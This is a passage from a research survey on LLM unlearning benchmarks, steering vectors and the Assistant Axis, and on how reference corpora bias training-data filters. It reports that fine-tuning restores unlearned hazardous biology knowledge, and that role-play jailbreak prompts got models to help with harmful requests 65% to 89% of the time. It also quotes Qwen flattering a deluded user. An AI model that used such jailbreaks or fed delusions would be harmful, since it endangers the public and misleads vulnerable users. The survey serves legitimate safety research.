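Researchers usually test forgetting and retention with separate questions. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a critique of unlearning benchmarks, found this design in 82% of the 72 unlearning papers from 2024 that they surveyed. A method can score well on such tests just by telling the two kinds of question apart. To demonstrate this, they wrote a filter for TOFU that removes no knowledge from the model and refuses whenever a question or answer contains the full name of an author in the forget set. The filter blocked at least 99.7% of the forget questions and none of the retain questions.

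Questions that ask about both the forget set and the retain set expose this weakness. One prompt asked which author was born in Astana on 7 February 1952 and which was born in Accra on 17 July 1953. The first, Nikolai Abilov, was in the forget set, and the second, Adwoa Ampomah, was in the retain set. A model retrained without the forget set named Ampomah and gave no name for the other author, which is the ideal result.

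Two unlearning methods failed on a prompt that combined a question about a forgotten author with one the model should still have answered. A model trained with a form of DPO to decline questions about forgotten authors refused the whole prompt, so the user got neither answer. ECO uses a classifier to detect forget questions and scrambles them before they reach the model. It classified the combined prompt as harmless, and the model named both authors, including the one it was supposed to have forgotten.

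In a larger test on TOFU, both methods did well on retain questions asked alone but much worse when each question was paired with a forget question. Gradient ascent's score started lower but barely changed with pairing. Testing retain and forget questions only separately would have missed this, its one advantage.

Thaker and colleagues also replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the WMDP forget text. The original Zephyr-7B's accuracy generally rose, probably because the new option was easy to rule out, but the RMU model's accuracy fell by about 28 percentage points, to near chance. A single term associated with the hazardous text may be enough to trigger the meaningless activations that RMU creates.

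Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) turned these ideas into a benchmark called BLUR. It pairs forget questions with retain questions from four existing benchmarks, and measures how much of the original model's answer to the retain question appears in the unlearned model's answer to the pair. BLUR also replaces wrong options in MMLU questions with terms from the forget text. The table gives results for models unlearned on WMDP. SCRUB trains a model to disagree with the original on forget data and agree with it on retain data.

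| Method | Overlap, retain question alone | Overlap, paired with a forget question | MMLU | MMLU with forget terms as wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.23 | 0.06 | 57.8% | 58.5% |
| NPO | 0.19 | 0.06 | 57.5% | 56.8% |
| NPO with a KL retain loss | 0.20 | 0.03 | 57.6% | 59.5% |
| SCRUB | 0.33 | 0.10 | 59.6% | 60.2% |
| RMU | Not tested | Not tested | 61.0% | 49.7% |

Every method in the table except RMU largely maintained its accuracy when the wrong options changed. Hu and colleagues suggest that these methods make forget terms less likely, which helps the model rule them out. RMU started with the highest MMLU accuracy and ended with the lowest.

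Every method's score dropped on the paired questions, but the size of the drop is hard to interpret because BLUR gives no overlap score for the original model on the same pairs. Answering two questions at once changes a model's wording even without unlearning. In one example, the original model stated a different theorem when a question about Euler's theorem followed one about norovirus, so its overlap score would have been low. A fair comparison would subtract the original model's drop from each method's drop.

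In its last test, BLUR fine-tunes the unlearned models on harmless text to see whether forgotten knowledge returns. After fine-tuning on text loosely related to the WMDP forget set, answers to forget questions overlapped more with the original model's under all three unlearning methods tested. The overlap rose from 0.12 to 0.31 for gradient ascent, from 0.08 to 0.26 for NPO and from 0.21 to 0.28 for SCRUB.

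Some questions can't be divided into a part to forget and a part to keep. Hu and colleagues give the example of asking whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. Botox is made from botulinum toxin, which could also be used as a weapon. They consider it unclear how a good unlearned model should respond.

### Virology and the dual-use boundary

Virology raises the same difficulty for a whole field because its knowledge is *dual-use*. Facts that help researchers develop a vaccine may also help someone make a virus more dangerous. The standard WMDP evaluation includes MMLU's virology questions among those a model should still answer after unlearning. In results that Thaker and colleagues reproduce from the WMDP paper, RMU lowered accuracy on these questions from 52.4% to 25.9%, which is about chance, while accuracy across all MMLU subjects fell by only one percentage point.

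The same pattern appears in much newer models. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes REX, a method for models built from many separate components called experts. REX adds new experts, trains the model to process hazardous text through them, and then removes them. A light application of RMU weakens the hazardous knowledge that remains. The table gives MMLU accuracy before and after REX removed hazardous biology.

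| Model | Ten biology and health subjects | All other subjects | Share of the total decrease from the ten subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 86.9% to 66.9% | 81.7% to 79.0% | 57% |
| Intern-S2 | 88.7% to 68.2% | 84.4% to 83.2% | 75% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 81.5% to 59.8% | 73.1% to 70.3% | 58% |

The ten subjects make up 15% of MMLU's questions, so a 20-point loss in them lowers the overall score by only 3. These figures come from a single method. In the one comparison with ordinary RMU, on Gemma, accuracy in the ten subjects was similar, at 60.4%.

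Developers have to decide which of these losses are acceptable, and distance from the dangerous material gives them only limited guidance. Few people would want a model to lose its knowledge of herd immunity, which is fairly far from influenza B virus in RippleBench's ranking. But avian influenza is among the nearest 50 articles, and poultry farmers have good reason to ask about it. Rinberg and colleagues do not specify an ideal damage curve, because the right balance depends on the application.

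Ko and colleagues treat the loss of any information answerable from the forget set as intended. For RMU, however, the forget set consists of biology papers that contain much harmless information. They think this is why their filter discarded almost 90% of the adjacent questions. The 45.7% failure rate therefore doesn't count the loss of harmless facts that appear in those papers, even though that loss still affects students who need them.

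Some loss may be unavoidable, as in the linear example with four weights. Rinberg and colleagues cite an observation by Barez and others that a model can rebuild a dangerous capability from harmless pieces of knowledge, so removing the capability may require removing some of that knowledge too. A better method or retain set could in principle prevent other losses. For example, unlearning one subject may also suppress an unrelated one just because the two often appear together in the training data.

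The harm falls mainly on people who ask about biology and health, such as nursing students and patients, while everyone benefits if a deliberately caused pandemic becomes less likely. People who can consult textbooks or another model lose less. A model that answers a vaccine question with gibberish wastes a patient's time, but a fluent wrong answer could affect their treatment. Multiple-choice tests do not distinguish between these two failures.

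The argument for accepting these losses is that the possible harm is so large. Suppose that users ask a model ten million harmless virology questions a year, unlearning spoils four million of the answers, and each spoiled answer costs someone a dollar's worth of time. If a pandemic would cost a trillion dollars, unlearning is worth the loss as long as it lowers the yearly probability of one by more than four in a million. These figures are invented, but when the possible harm is this large, even a very small reduction in risk could justify losing a lot of useful knowledge. The argument is strongest for models with publicly available weights, because users can remove any external filter.

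Anyone can also fine-tune these models, which may undo the benefit of unlearning. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned versions of Qwen3.5 on ordinary instructions that excluded life-science data. Accuracy on WMDP's biology questions rose from 44.1% to 78.3% for the RMU version, close to the original model's 83.2%. For REX it rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, while accuracy in the ten biology and health subjects recovered from 66.9% to 72.8%. If someone planning an attack can restore the knowledge this easily, RMU leaves other users with a less capable model and reduces the risk only slightly.

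Jin and colleagues suggest releasing two versions, a public one without the added experts and a full one for authorised users. After fine-tuning, the full version of Qwen3.5 scored 81.7% on WMDP's biology questions and the public version 42.8%. Releasing both would spare approved researchers most of the loss, but the developer would have to decide who qualifies. It would probably approve a vaccine laboratory but leave a teenager revising for a biology exam with the public version.

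## The comparison examples behind steering vectors

Steering, unlike unlearning, leaves a model's weights alone and changes its activations while it writes. The steering vector for a trait is usually the difference between two averages from one layer:

v = average activation on the positive examples − average activation on the negative examples

When the model runs, researchers add λ · v to its activations at that layer. A positive λ should strengthen the trait, and a negative λ should weaken it.

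The negative examples define the vector as much as the positive ones do, because shifting either average changes the vector by the same amount, with only the sign differing. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) prove that v is the best constant shift from negative to positive examples, in that it minimises the average squared distance between each shifted negative example and its positive partner. The proof takes the negative examples as given, so a vector can be optimal for its contrast set and still contain much besides the trait.

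Suppose activations have only two coordinates, cruelty and formality. A researcher collects cruel letters written in formal language, and their average activation is (2, 1).

| Negative examples | Their average | Resulting vector |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chat | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Formal text without cruelty | (0, 1) | (2, 0) |

Only the second vector isolates cruelty. Subtracting it from an insulting chat message at (2, 0) gives (0, 0), which is ordinary chat. Subtracting the first vector gives (0, −1), so the message loses its cruelty but also becomes less formal than ordinary chat. Collecting more neutral chat would not correct the first vector, because the average of that chat would still be (0, 0).

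### Opposites, neutral samples and averages

The negative examples for a steering vector can show the opposite behaviour, come from a neutral sample or cover many behaviours. Setting the steering coefficient λ to zero leaves the model unchanged in every case, but the choice of negative examples changes the zero point of the trait. Subtracting the whole vector from the average activation on the positive examples gives the average activation on the negative ones, so the negative examples for a cruelty vector determine what "no cruelty" means.

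| Comparison | Negative examples for cruelty | What an average cruel text becomes without the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite behaviour | Kind replies | Kind |
| Neutral sample | Ordinary replies | Ordinary, with whatever cruelty ordinary replies contain |
| Average over many behaviours | Replies that are cruel, kind, bored, proud and so on | The average of the behaviours on the list |

If the comparison examples show the opposite of the target behavior, subtracting the whole steering vector overshoots neutral. For example, if cruel letters average (2, 1) and kind formal letters average (−2, 1), the vector is (4, 0), and subtracting half of it is enough to remove the cruelty.

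Opposite examples are also hard to match in other respects. For formality, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs a request for a professional email about quarterly results with a request to text a friend about the quarter. These requests also differ in medium and reader.

Some traits, such as belonging to the fantasy genre, have no obvious opposite. To steer stories toward a genre, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, subtracted the average activation on a sample of general training text instead of activations on opposite examples. This removes an offset that all of a model's activations share, whatever the text is about.

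Without a baseline, their raw averages for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, all pointed toward the same words, such as "unthinkable" and "enormous". After they subtracted the baseline, the fantasy vector pointed toward "enchanted" and "mystical", and the sports vector toward "victorious" and "triumph". In another model, they used vectors to trigger six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. At one layer, average accuracy was 45.7% with the subtraction and 29.2% without it, but the subtraction did not help at every layer.

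Research on emotions often compares each emotion with an average over many. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) used Gemma 2 27B to repeat part of Sofroniew and colleagues' study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. Each emotion's vector was the average activation on its stories minus the average over all 171 emotions. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) compares each of eight emotions with the average of the other seven.

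Including an emotion in its own baseline changes only the length of its vector, but the choice of the other emotions can change its direction. Suppose every pleasant emotion has a pleasantness of 1 and every unpleasant one has −1. The list of eight has four of each, so when the target is joy, the other seven average −1/7. Subtracting that average gives joy's vector a pleasantness of about 1.14. If the other seven were all pleasant, its pleasantness would be zero. The vector would then contain only what distinguishes joy from love, gratitude and the other pleasant emotions, and adding it might not make a sad text happier.

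Following the original study, Hollowell also used neutral dialogues in another way, by finding the main directions in which activations vary across them and removing those directions from each emotion vector. In the cruelty example, if neutral text varied mainly in formality, this step would turn (2, 1) into (2, 0), even with neutral chat as the negative examples. If neutral text varied in cruelty, the step would also remove part of the cruelty.

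Sofroniew and colleagues did not publish their neutral dialogues, so Hollowell generated 500 new ones from their published prompt. The main direction of variation among the emotions accounted for 26.7% of the total, against about 27% in the original. It correlated with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are at 0.72, against 0.81 in the original. The broad structure was therefore similar with different neutral text, stories and model, though Hollowell did not steer the model with the vectors. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) applies the same kind of correction with only 40 neutral stories.

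### Different directions with similar average effects

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested how much the format of the examples matters. They steered Llama-2-7B-chat, an older model, on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about personality, politics and potentially dangerous behaviour. Each question had one answer that matched the target behaviour and one that did not.

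The researchers built vectors from seven types of prompt. The types differed in whether the prompt ended with the answer, whether it included an instruction encouraging or discouraging the behaviour, and whether it included five worked examples. They built each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others by measuring how far it shifted the model toward the answer that matched the behaviour.

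Averaged over the 36 sets, all seven types shifted the model in the intended direction, and none was clearly the best. But the vectors often had little in common. The cosine similarity between vectors from the same questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Steering was also unreliable with every type. It moved about a third of the test questions in the wrong direction, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets.

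This is good evidence that the format matters little for the average effect. It is weaker evidence about the choice between an opposite, a neutral sample and a broad average, because every type contrasted a behaviour with its opposite or absence. The researchers also measured only the target behaviour. In the cruelty example, (2, 1) and (2, 0) increase cruelty by the same amount, so a test of cruelty alone would rate them equally, even though (2, 1) also makes the text more formal.

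*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis that extends this work, examines when steering fails. On the six sets where steering worked best, between 9.5% and 22.5% of questions moved in the wrong direction, depending on the prompt type. On the six where it worked worst, about half did, and some prompt types had a negative average effect.

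Two measurements predicted how well steering worked: how clearly the positive and negative activations separated along the vector, and how well the individual pairs agreed. Each pair of examples has its own activation difference, and the steering vector is the average of those differences. If two differences are (3, 4) and (3, −4), each has a length of 5, but their average is (3, 0), with a length of 3, because the second coordinates cancel. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the sets that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long in the hardest sets, where much more had cancelled.

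However, pairs can agree without forming a good contrast set. When prompts gave an instruction and left out the answer, ten pairs produced almost the same vector as 500 for most sets, but those vectors steered no more reliably. This may be because every pair contained the same kind of instruction. A difference in wording that recurs in every pair does not cancel out, so it can make a vector very stable without making it a better measure of the trait.

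Braun concludes that steering is unreliable mainly because of how the model represents a behaviour, and that better prompts cannot fix this when no single direction captures the behaviour. In support of this, question sets that were hard to steer with one prompt type were usually hard to steer with the others. For individual questions, the correlations between prompt types were much weaker and sometimes negative. Changing the examples can therefore leave the average effect about the same while changing which questions steering makes worse. The evidence is correlational and comes from one model and one question format.

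### Length, format and narrow comparisons

Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) warn in *AutoLexSteer* that differences between the positive and negative examples in length, syntax, answer format and task framing can end up in the steering vector. They designed a contrast set to reduce these differences but did not measure how much each one contributes.

Both sides of the contrast are lists of clues to a word. The positive list for steering from "treasury" to "bank" might be "money, finance, teller, account", and the negative list "money, finance, bonds, reserve". Subtracting one side from the other cancels the shared clues. An automatic filter discards any pair of lists whose lengths differ by more than two tokens.

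They used the same approach for behaviours and compared it with *contrastive activation addition* (CAA), the standard difference of means built from multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o scored Llama-3.1-8B's responses from 0 to 2 for how clearly they showed the target behaviour. For refusal, the relevant prompts were harmful requests and the others were harmless requests. For honesty, the relevant prompts were leading claims by users and the others were reasonable opinions. A high score on the other prompts means needless refusal or disagreement.

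| | Refusal, relevant prompts | Refusal, other prompts | Honesty, relevant prompts | Honesty, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| CAA | 1.36 | 0.58 | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| Clue lists | 1.66 | 0.28 | 1.54 | 0.30 |

The clue lists had a stronger effect where the researchers wanted one, and they increased needless refusal and disagreement above the unsteered level by less than half as much. A test of the target behaviour alone would miss this difference in side effects. But the two methods used different source material, and the clue-list vector averaged three contrasts, such as refusing versus complying and refusing versus explaining. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the gain came from matching length and format.

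The experiments on single words offer more direct evidence about the negative side. Wang and colleagues built several vectors for each target word, each using a different source word, such as "treasury" or "lender" for "bank". For the three targets they report, the cosine similarities between these vectors were only about 0.3 to 0.4, but the shared clues also changed with the source word.

A vector built from a narrow comparison also had a narrow effect. The vector built from "treasury" turned sentences that would have ended in "treasury" into sentences about a bank, but it could push a sentence that would have ended in "lender" toward some other related word. Averaging vectors from five source words broadened the effect. The combined vector scored 0.59 out of 2 for moving the text toward the target on sentences that called for related words outside those five, compared with 0.23 on unrelated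 sentences.

### Side effects on other behaviours

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering one behaviour changes others. They defined 67 behaviours, such as explaining in depth, being concise and disclosing uncertainty, and built each steering vector by contrasting prompts that express the behaviour with prompts that suppress it. They then steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B at five strengths on 96 prompts. Another model scored every response for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4.

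Between 33% and 50% of the pairs tested showed a statistically significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 pairs for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so disturbing the activations does not by itself explain the results.

Side effects were often asymmetric. Steering Gemma-3-4B to be more thorough made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it to disclose more uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. A common safety check compares two vectors by cosine similarity, which is the same in both directions and so cannot predict how the two effects will differ. The best version of this check explained only 23% of the variation in side effects.

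Ong and colleagues therefore developed a method for forecasting a vector's effects without steered text. It estimates how the vector changes the activations a few layers later, then uses a separate detector for each behaviour to predict whether that behaviour will increase or decrease. For the strongest predicted effects, it got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was worse at predicting the size of an effect, which depended mostly on how sensitive the behaviour was to steering in general.

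Steering tended to make responses either more elaborate or more terse, whatever its purpose, and this pattern explained about 64% of the variation in all three models. Poorly matched examples could cause this if the positive examples for many behaviours were more elaborate than the negative ones. The models might also link these behaviours internally, in which case better-matched examples would not remove the pattern. Response length accounted for at most 19% of the side effects, so length alone does not explain the pattern. Rebuilding the vectors from examples that match in elaborateness would help separate the two possible causes, but the study used the same kind of contrast throughout.

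### Harmless instructions and persona vectors

Some baselines represent a model's ordinary character as well as text without a trait. Research on refusal has often used harmless instructions as such a baseline, subtracting the model's average activation on them from its average on harmful instructions. The resulting vector can mix what makes a request dangerous with what makes the model decline. If the harmless instructions include no innocent questions about chemistry, the vector may also partly represent chemistry as a topic.

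*C-ΔΘ* (2026) describes a design that avoids this problem by using the same harmless instructions in the positive and negative examples. It pairs each of 100 instructions with each of 100 refusals to make 10,000 positive examples, and with each of 100 compliant replies to make 10,000 negative ones. The instructions cancel, as in matched counterparts for unlearning, leaving only the difference between refusing and complying. The ordinary case is then a model that complies, and whoever writes the 100 compliant replies decides how it sounds.

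Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors* in 2025 to monitor and control traits such as flattery and a tendency to invent facts. As Lambert explains, the method starts from a plain-language description of a trait and automatically produces a vector from two groups of responses, one with the trait and one without. Developers can subtract the vector to suppress the trait, or use it to detect whether fine-tuning has changed a model's character.

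Whoever writes the description of the trait therefore makes much of the value judgement. If the description counts all praise as flattery, the responses without flattery will be cold, and subtracting the vector will make the model colder. If it counts only false praise, those responses can stay warm. This is easy to overlook when the process is automated, because the user may never read the baseline responses. Lambert also describes later work that extracts ten vectors, one for each end of five broad personality dimensions. Such a method does not have to assume that becoming less outgoing is the exact reverse of becoming more outgoing.

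### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) use the model's default character as the positive side of the contrast. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts, and had each model answer 240 questions in every role under five different prompts. They also collected default answers to the same questions, using either no system prompt or an instruction such as "Respond as yourself". The axis is the average activation for these default answers minus the average over the roles.

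The researchers found a similar direction when they looked for the main way the roles differed from one another, so this direction does not come solely from using the default as a reference. The two had a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. The direction found from the roles ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to reviewers and consultants. A different list of roles could still have given a different result.

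The models tended to drift away from the default in some long conversations, such as emotional ones and discussions of the model's own nature. They stayed close to it in coding and writing tasks. In one simulated conversation, Qwen's reply to a user with growing delusions included the line "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind."

To limit drift, Lu and colleagues use *activation capping*, which puts a floor under an activation's position on the axis:

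h ← h − v · min( h · v − τ, 0 )

Here h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to a length of 1, and τ is the floor. If τ is 3 and the activation's position along v is 1, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2 · v and raises the position to 3. If the position is already 5, the minimum is 0 and the activation stays the same. Ordinary steering would shift both activations by the same amount. The researchers set the floor close to the average position of default answers and applied it at several layers.

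The researchers tested capping on Qwen and Llama with 1,100 prompts that tell a model to play a character who would help with harmful requests. Without capping, such prompts had succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across all three models. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers used these scores to choose the layers and the floor, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Capping also improved the model's replies in their examples of drift, including the conversation with the deluded user.

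Post-training gives a model its usual character, so the default assistant in this work mostly reflects its developer's idea of an assistant. The traits closest to the default were calm and methodical for Gemma, educational and earnest for Qwen, and diplomatic and supportive for Llama, so capping preserves a different personality in each model.

The axis also contains associations that perhaps nobody chose. Lu and colleagues applied it to Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B before post-training and asked the models to complete sentences about themselves. When steered toward the assistant, the models described themselves more often as therapists and consultants and less often as people with a religious or spiritual purpose. Steering also made Llama's characters less creative and curious. A user who wants help with a sermon or a strange poem might prefer a model that can move further from the default.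 None of the four tests measured creative writing.

Distance from the default is also a poor measure of harm, because the axis measures how typical behavior is of the model, not whether it is acceptable. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but models playing demons gave more harmful answers. Across many roles, position on the axis correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers, with a magnitude of 0.39 to 0.52.

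Still, developers have strong practical reasons to use the default as a baseline. They can sample it by running the model, and they will usually have tested it more than any other character the model can play. Without the role-playing prompts, the three models gave harmful answers to the same kinds of request only 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. Responses close to the default were very rarely harmful, so a developer can block many dangerous characters without listing them. Capping also leaves activations above the floor unchanged, which may be why it had so few side effects in the tests.

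This case depends on the default being good. Lu and colleagues distinguish between building a model's character and keeping it stable, and capping only keeps it stable. If an assistant flatters its users by default, a developer has no reason to expect that a floor near its average behaviour will reduce the flattery.

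## Reference corpora in quality and toxicity filters

Training-data filters act before training begins, unlike steering and unlearning, which act on an existing model. Developers usually start with a web crawl, which contains a lot of spam and badly formatted text, and keep the part that a filter scores as good. Many filters score text by how similar it is to a reference corpus.

### How a quality classifier scores text

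A developer builds a typical quality classifier in four steps:

1. Take a sample of the reference corpus, such as Wikipedia, and label it positive.
2. Take an equally large random sample of raw web pages and label it negative.
3. Convert each document into numbers, such as word counts or an embedding, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart.
4. Score every web document with the classifier and keep those with high scores.

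Nobody judges individual pages in this process. The negative sample contains whatever is on the web, including excellent pages.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, give the score that an ideal classifier would assign to a document x:

s(x) = p_ref(x) / ( p_ref(x) + p_web(x) )

Here p_ref and p_web are the document's frequencies in the reference corpus and on the web. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the score, p_ref/(p_ref + p_web), by p_web gives r/(r + 1), where r = p_ref/p_web, so the score depends only on that ratio.

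Suppose that posts from gardening forums make up 1% of the web but 0.1% of the reference corpus. Their score is 0.001/(0.001 + 0.01), or about 0.09. The open dataset RedPajama used a cutoff of 0.25 for its quality classifier, which would exclude them. The posts may be accurate, well written and useful, but the score depends only on how common they are in the reference corpus and on the web. Another kind of document that also made up 0.1% of the reference corpus, but only 0.01% of the web, would score 0.91.

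Classifiers rely on features such as words, so a gardening post written like an encyclopedia article might pass the filter. Some developers also avoid a strict cutoff. For example, GPT-3's developers sampled documents according to their scores, so some low-scoring text got through.

GPT-3's quality filter used a reference corpus of Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. LLaMA's used pages cited by Wikipedia. The filter for DCLM, a more recent dataset, uses explanations from a Reddit forum and synthetic text written for training AI assistants. Wikipedia's editors, Reddit's voters or an older language model therefore help determine which text counts as high quality.

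### Filters that define what to keep or what to remove

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney et al., 2023) distinguishes filters that define what to keep from filters that define what to remove. The first kind, such as quality classifiers, treat text unlike their reference corpus as dispensable, while the second kind, such as lists of banned words, treat everything they do not flag as usable. If a kind of text is missing from both the reference corpus and the banned list, the classifier will probably drop it and the list will keep it.

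Filters defined by what they remove also depend on someone's examples. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, was trained on online comments that people had rated for insults, threats and similar content. C4, a cleaned collection of web text, excludes every page containing a word from a list originally made to keep offensive suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. The list includes "sex", which is reasonable to leave out of autocomplete but is common on medical pages.

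A quality filter is a poor substitute for a toxicity filter. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied quality classifiers to web text that mentioned named people. Sentences that toxicity filters had flagged were more likely than average to pass. With Wikipedia as the reference corpus, the classifier kept 85% of all sentences and more than 90% of the flagged ones. With OpenWebText, an open copy of the Reddit-linked pages, it kept 55% and 69%, respectively. One reason may be that books and other well-edited text often contain strong language and sex.

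### Trade-offs in a controlled experiment

Longpre and colleagues tested how both kinds of filter affect a model. They took C4 without its banned-word list, filtered it at several thresholds, and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on each version. To score quality, they used the classifier from Google's PaLM, whose reference corpus was Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. They used Perspective API to score toxicity. They then fine-tuned each model to answer questions and compared its performance with that of a model trained on all the data.

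| Text removed | Share of data kept | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quality | 91% | +2.5% |
| Lowest quality | 73% | +1.2% |
| Lowest quality | 46% | +0.7% |
| Highest quality | 73% | −3.1% |
| Most toxic | 95% | −0.7% |
| Most toxic | 76% | −2.0% |
| Most toxic | 61% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic | 92% | +1.7% |

Longpre and colleagues note that toxicity filtering might reduce performance because it leaves less data. Data quantity can't be the whole explanation, because a quality filter that kept 73% of the data improved performance, while a toxicity filter that kept 76% reduced it. Differences of about a point may still be due to chance.

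Toxicity filtering made models less likely to write toxic text, but also worse at recognising it. Quality filtering improved recognition by about 2% and made toxic output more common. Removing all books from the Pile, another dataset, reduced toxic output by 6.2%, but also reduced recognition of toxic text by 1.3% and question-answering performance by 2.7%. A company building a moderation tool and one building a reading tutor for children could reasonably choose different filters.

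Performance on questions about books fell at every quality threshold, by 2.2% to 6.7%, even though the classifier's reference corpus included books. Biomedical text tends to get low quality scores, but performance on biomedical questions rose at every threshold, by 1.7% to 6.1%. The opposite pattern would be more likely if the filter worked by making the data resemble the reference corpus.

### Whose text filters remove

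The gardening example suggests that a quality filter will disadvantage people whose writing is rare in the reference corpus. Gururangan and colleagues (2022) tested this on articles from US high school newspapers, so the type of publication was roughly constant. GPT-3's quality filter was more likely to rate articles highly if they came from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and urban areas. The filter's ratings did not match other measures of merit, such as factual accuracy or literary acclaim, although better-funded newspapers may sometimes be better edited.

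Subject matter can produce similar differences. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan et al., 2024) used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to identify who had made them. It compared ten filters, including four quality classifiers that differed only in their reference corpus, and found that some classifiers behaved like topic filters. Filters without a reference corpus can also have uneven effects. One set of rules about features such as length, repetition and symbols removed 19% of pages from legal websites and 47% from women's fashion sites. Many heavily filtered pages were product lists that had probably relied on pictures. The same rules varied much less by region, removing 26% of pages from northern Europe and 31% from eastern Asia.

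Errors in language identification also remove text. Lucy and colleagues found that English-language filters can discard English text from countries where English is not the main language, because the filters assume that each page contains only one language. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, warns that filtering removes minority dialects and languages with little online text, partly because language identification is unreliable for them.

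The largest reported differences are between dialects of English. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap et al., 2021) used a classifier to estimate the dialect of each page, then measured how many pages C4's banned-word list had removed. The list removed 42% of pages classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English. Only 31% of a sample of removed pages fell into groups of largely sexual documents. Other groups concerned science, medicine, law and politics.

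*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to 16 newer filters for language, toxicity and quality. Thirteen were more likely to remove text classified as African American Language than text classified as White Mainstream English. However, two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia in their reference corpus, so an encyclopedic baseline does not always produce this disparity.

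The dialect labels are a serious weakness in both studies, which used the same classifier. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American Language to check a sample of its labels on C4. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms and musicians' names. The test of 16 filters used web texts with a probability of at least 0.8, so some of the apparent bias against the dialect may come from filters correctly removing spam. In a separate test on text from known sources, 11 of the 16 filters favoured transcripts of natural conversation over both song lyrics and tweets. Such transcripts are rare online, and Deas and colleagues suggest that data sources may affect the dialect's representation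 more than filtering does.

**Gender and origin.** Stranisci and Hardmeier give more direct evidence about the reference corpus, because they changed it while keeping the type of classifier the same. They identified named people in web text and measured the percentage of mentions that each filter removed. They use "post-colonial" to mean people from formerly colonised countries and related minorities in the West.

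| People mentioned | Quality filter, Wikipedia as reference | Quality filter, OpenWebText as reference | C4's banned-word list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western men | 15.1% | 44.6% | 2.3% |
| Post-colonial men | 17.2% | 42.6% | 1.6% |
| Western women | 12.7% | 33.1% | 4.2% |
| Post-colonial women | 11.2% | 33.4% | 3.0% |

Switching from Wikipedia to OpenWebText roughly tripled the losses and changed which group lost most. Both quality filters removed mentions of men more often, while the banned-word list removed mentions of women more often. Across the harm filters combined, the most common occupation among the removed mentions of Western women was pornographic actor, so part of that difference reflects what the filters were meant to remove. The figures describe people prominent enough to be in the study's database, not the people who wrote the text.

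*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), a later audit, examined sentences that at least one of four toxicity filters had flagged. C4's list flagged a much larger share of these sentences for some groups than for others, including 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of slurs showed a small difference in the other direction, at 3.5% and 5.7%. For sentences mentioning Central America, C4's list flagged 99.3%, while two machine-learning classifiers flagged 8.1% and 0.4%. These percentages exclude sentences that no filter flagged, so they show which filters flagged the sentences rather than how much text about each group was lost.

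Two linguistics students who read 500 sentences for the audit would have kept 88.5% of those that filters flagged. This probably overstates how often readers and filters disagree, since Stranisci and colleagues chose many of the sentences because the automated systems disagreed on them. The students' reasons also conflicted. They wanted to remove some advertisements for sex work as degrading but keep others so that sex workers would remain visible in the data.

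### Why quality filtering helps

These studies are often taken to show that a filter gives a model the values of its reference corpus. That conclusion holds only if the filtered data resembles the corpus, an assumption Nait Saada and colleagues tested. They ranked documents in RedPajama-V2, a large web dataset, by their similarity to one of several reference corpora. They trained models with 350 million parameters on smaller and smaller fractions of the top-ranked documents, always keeping enough text to train without repeating any.

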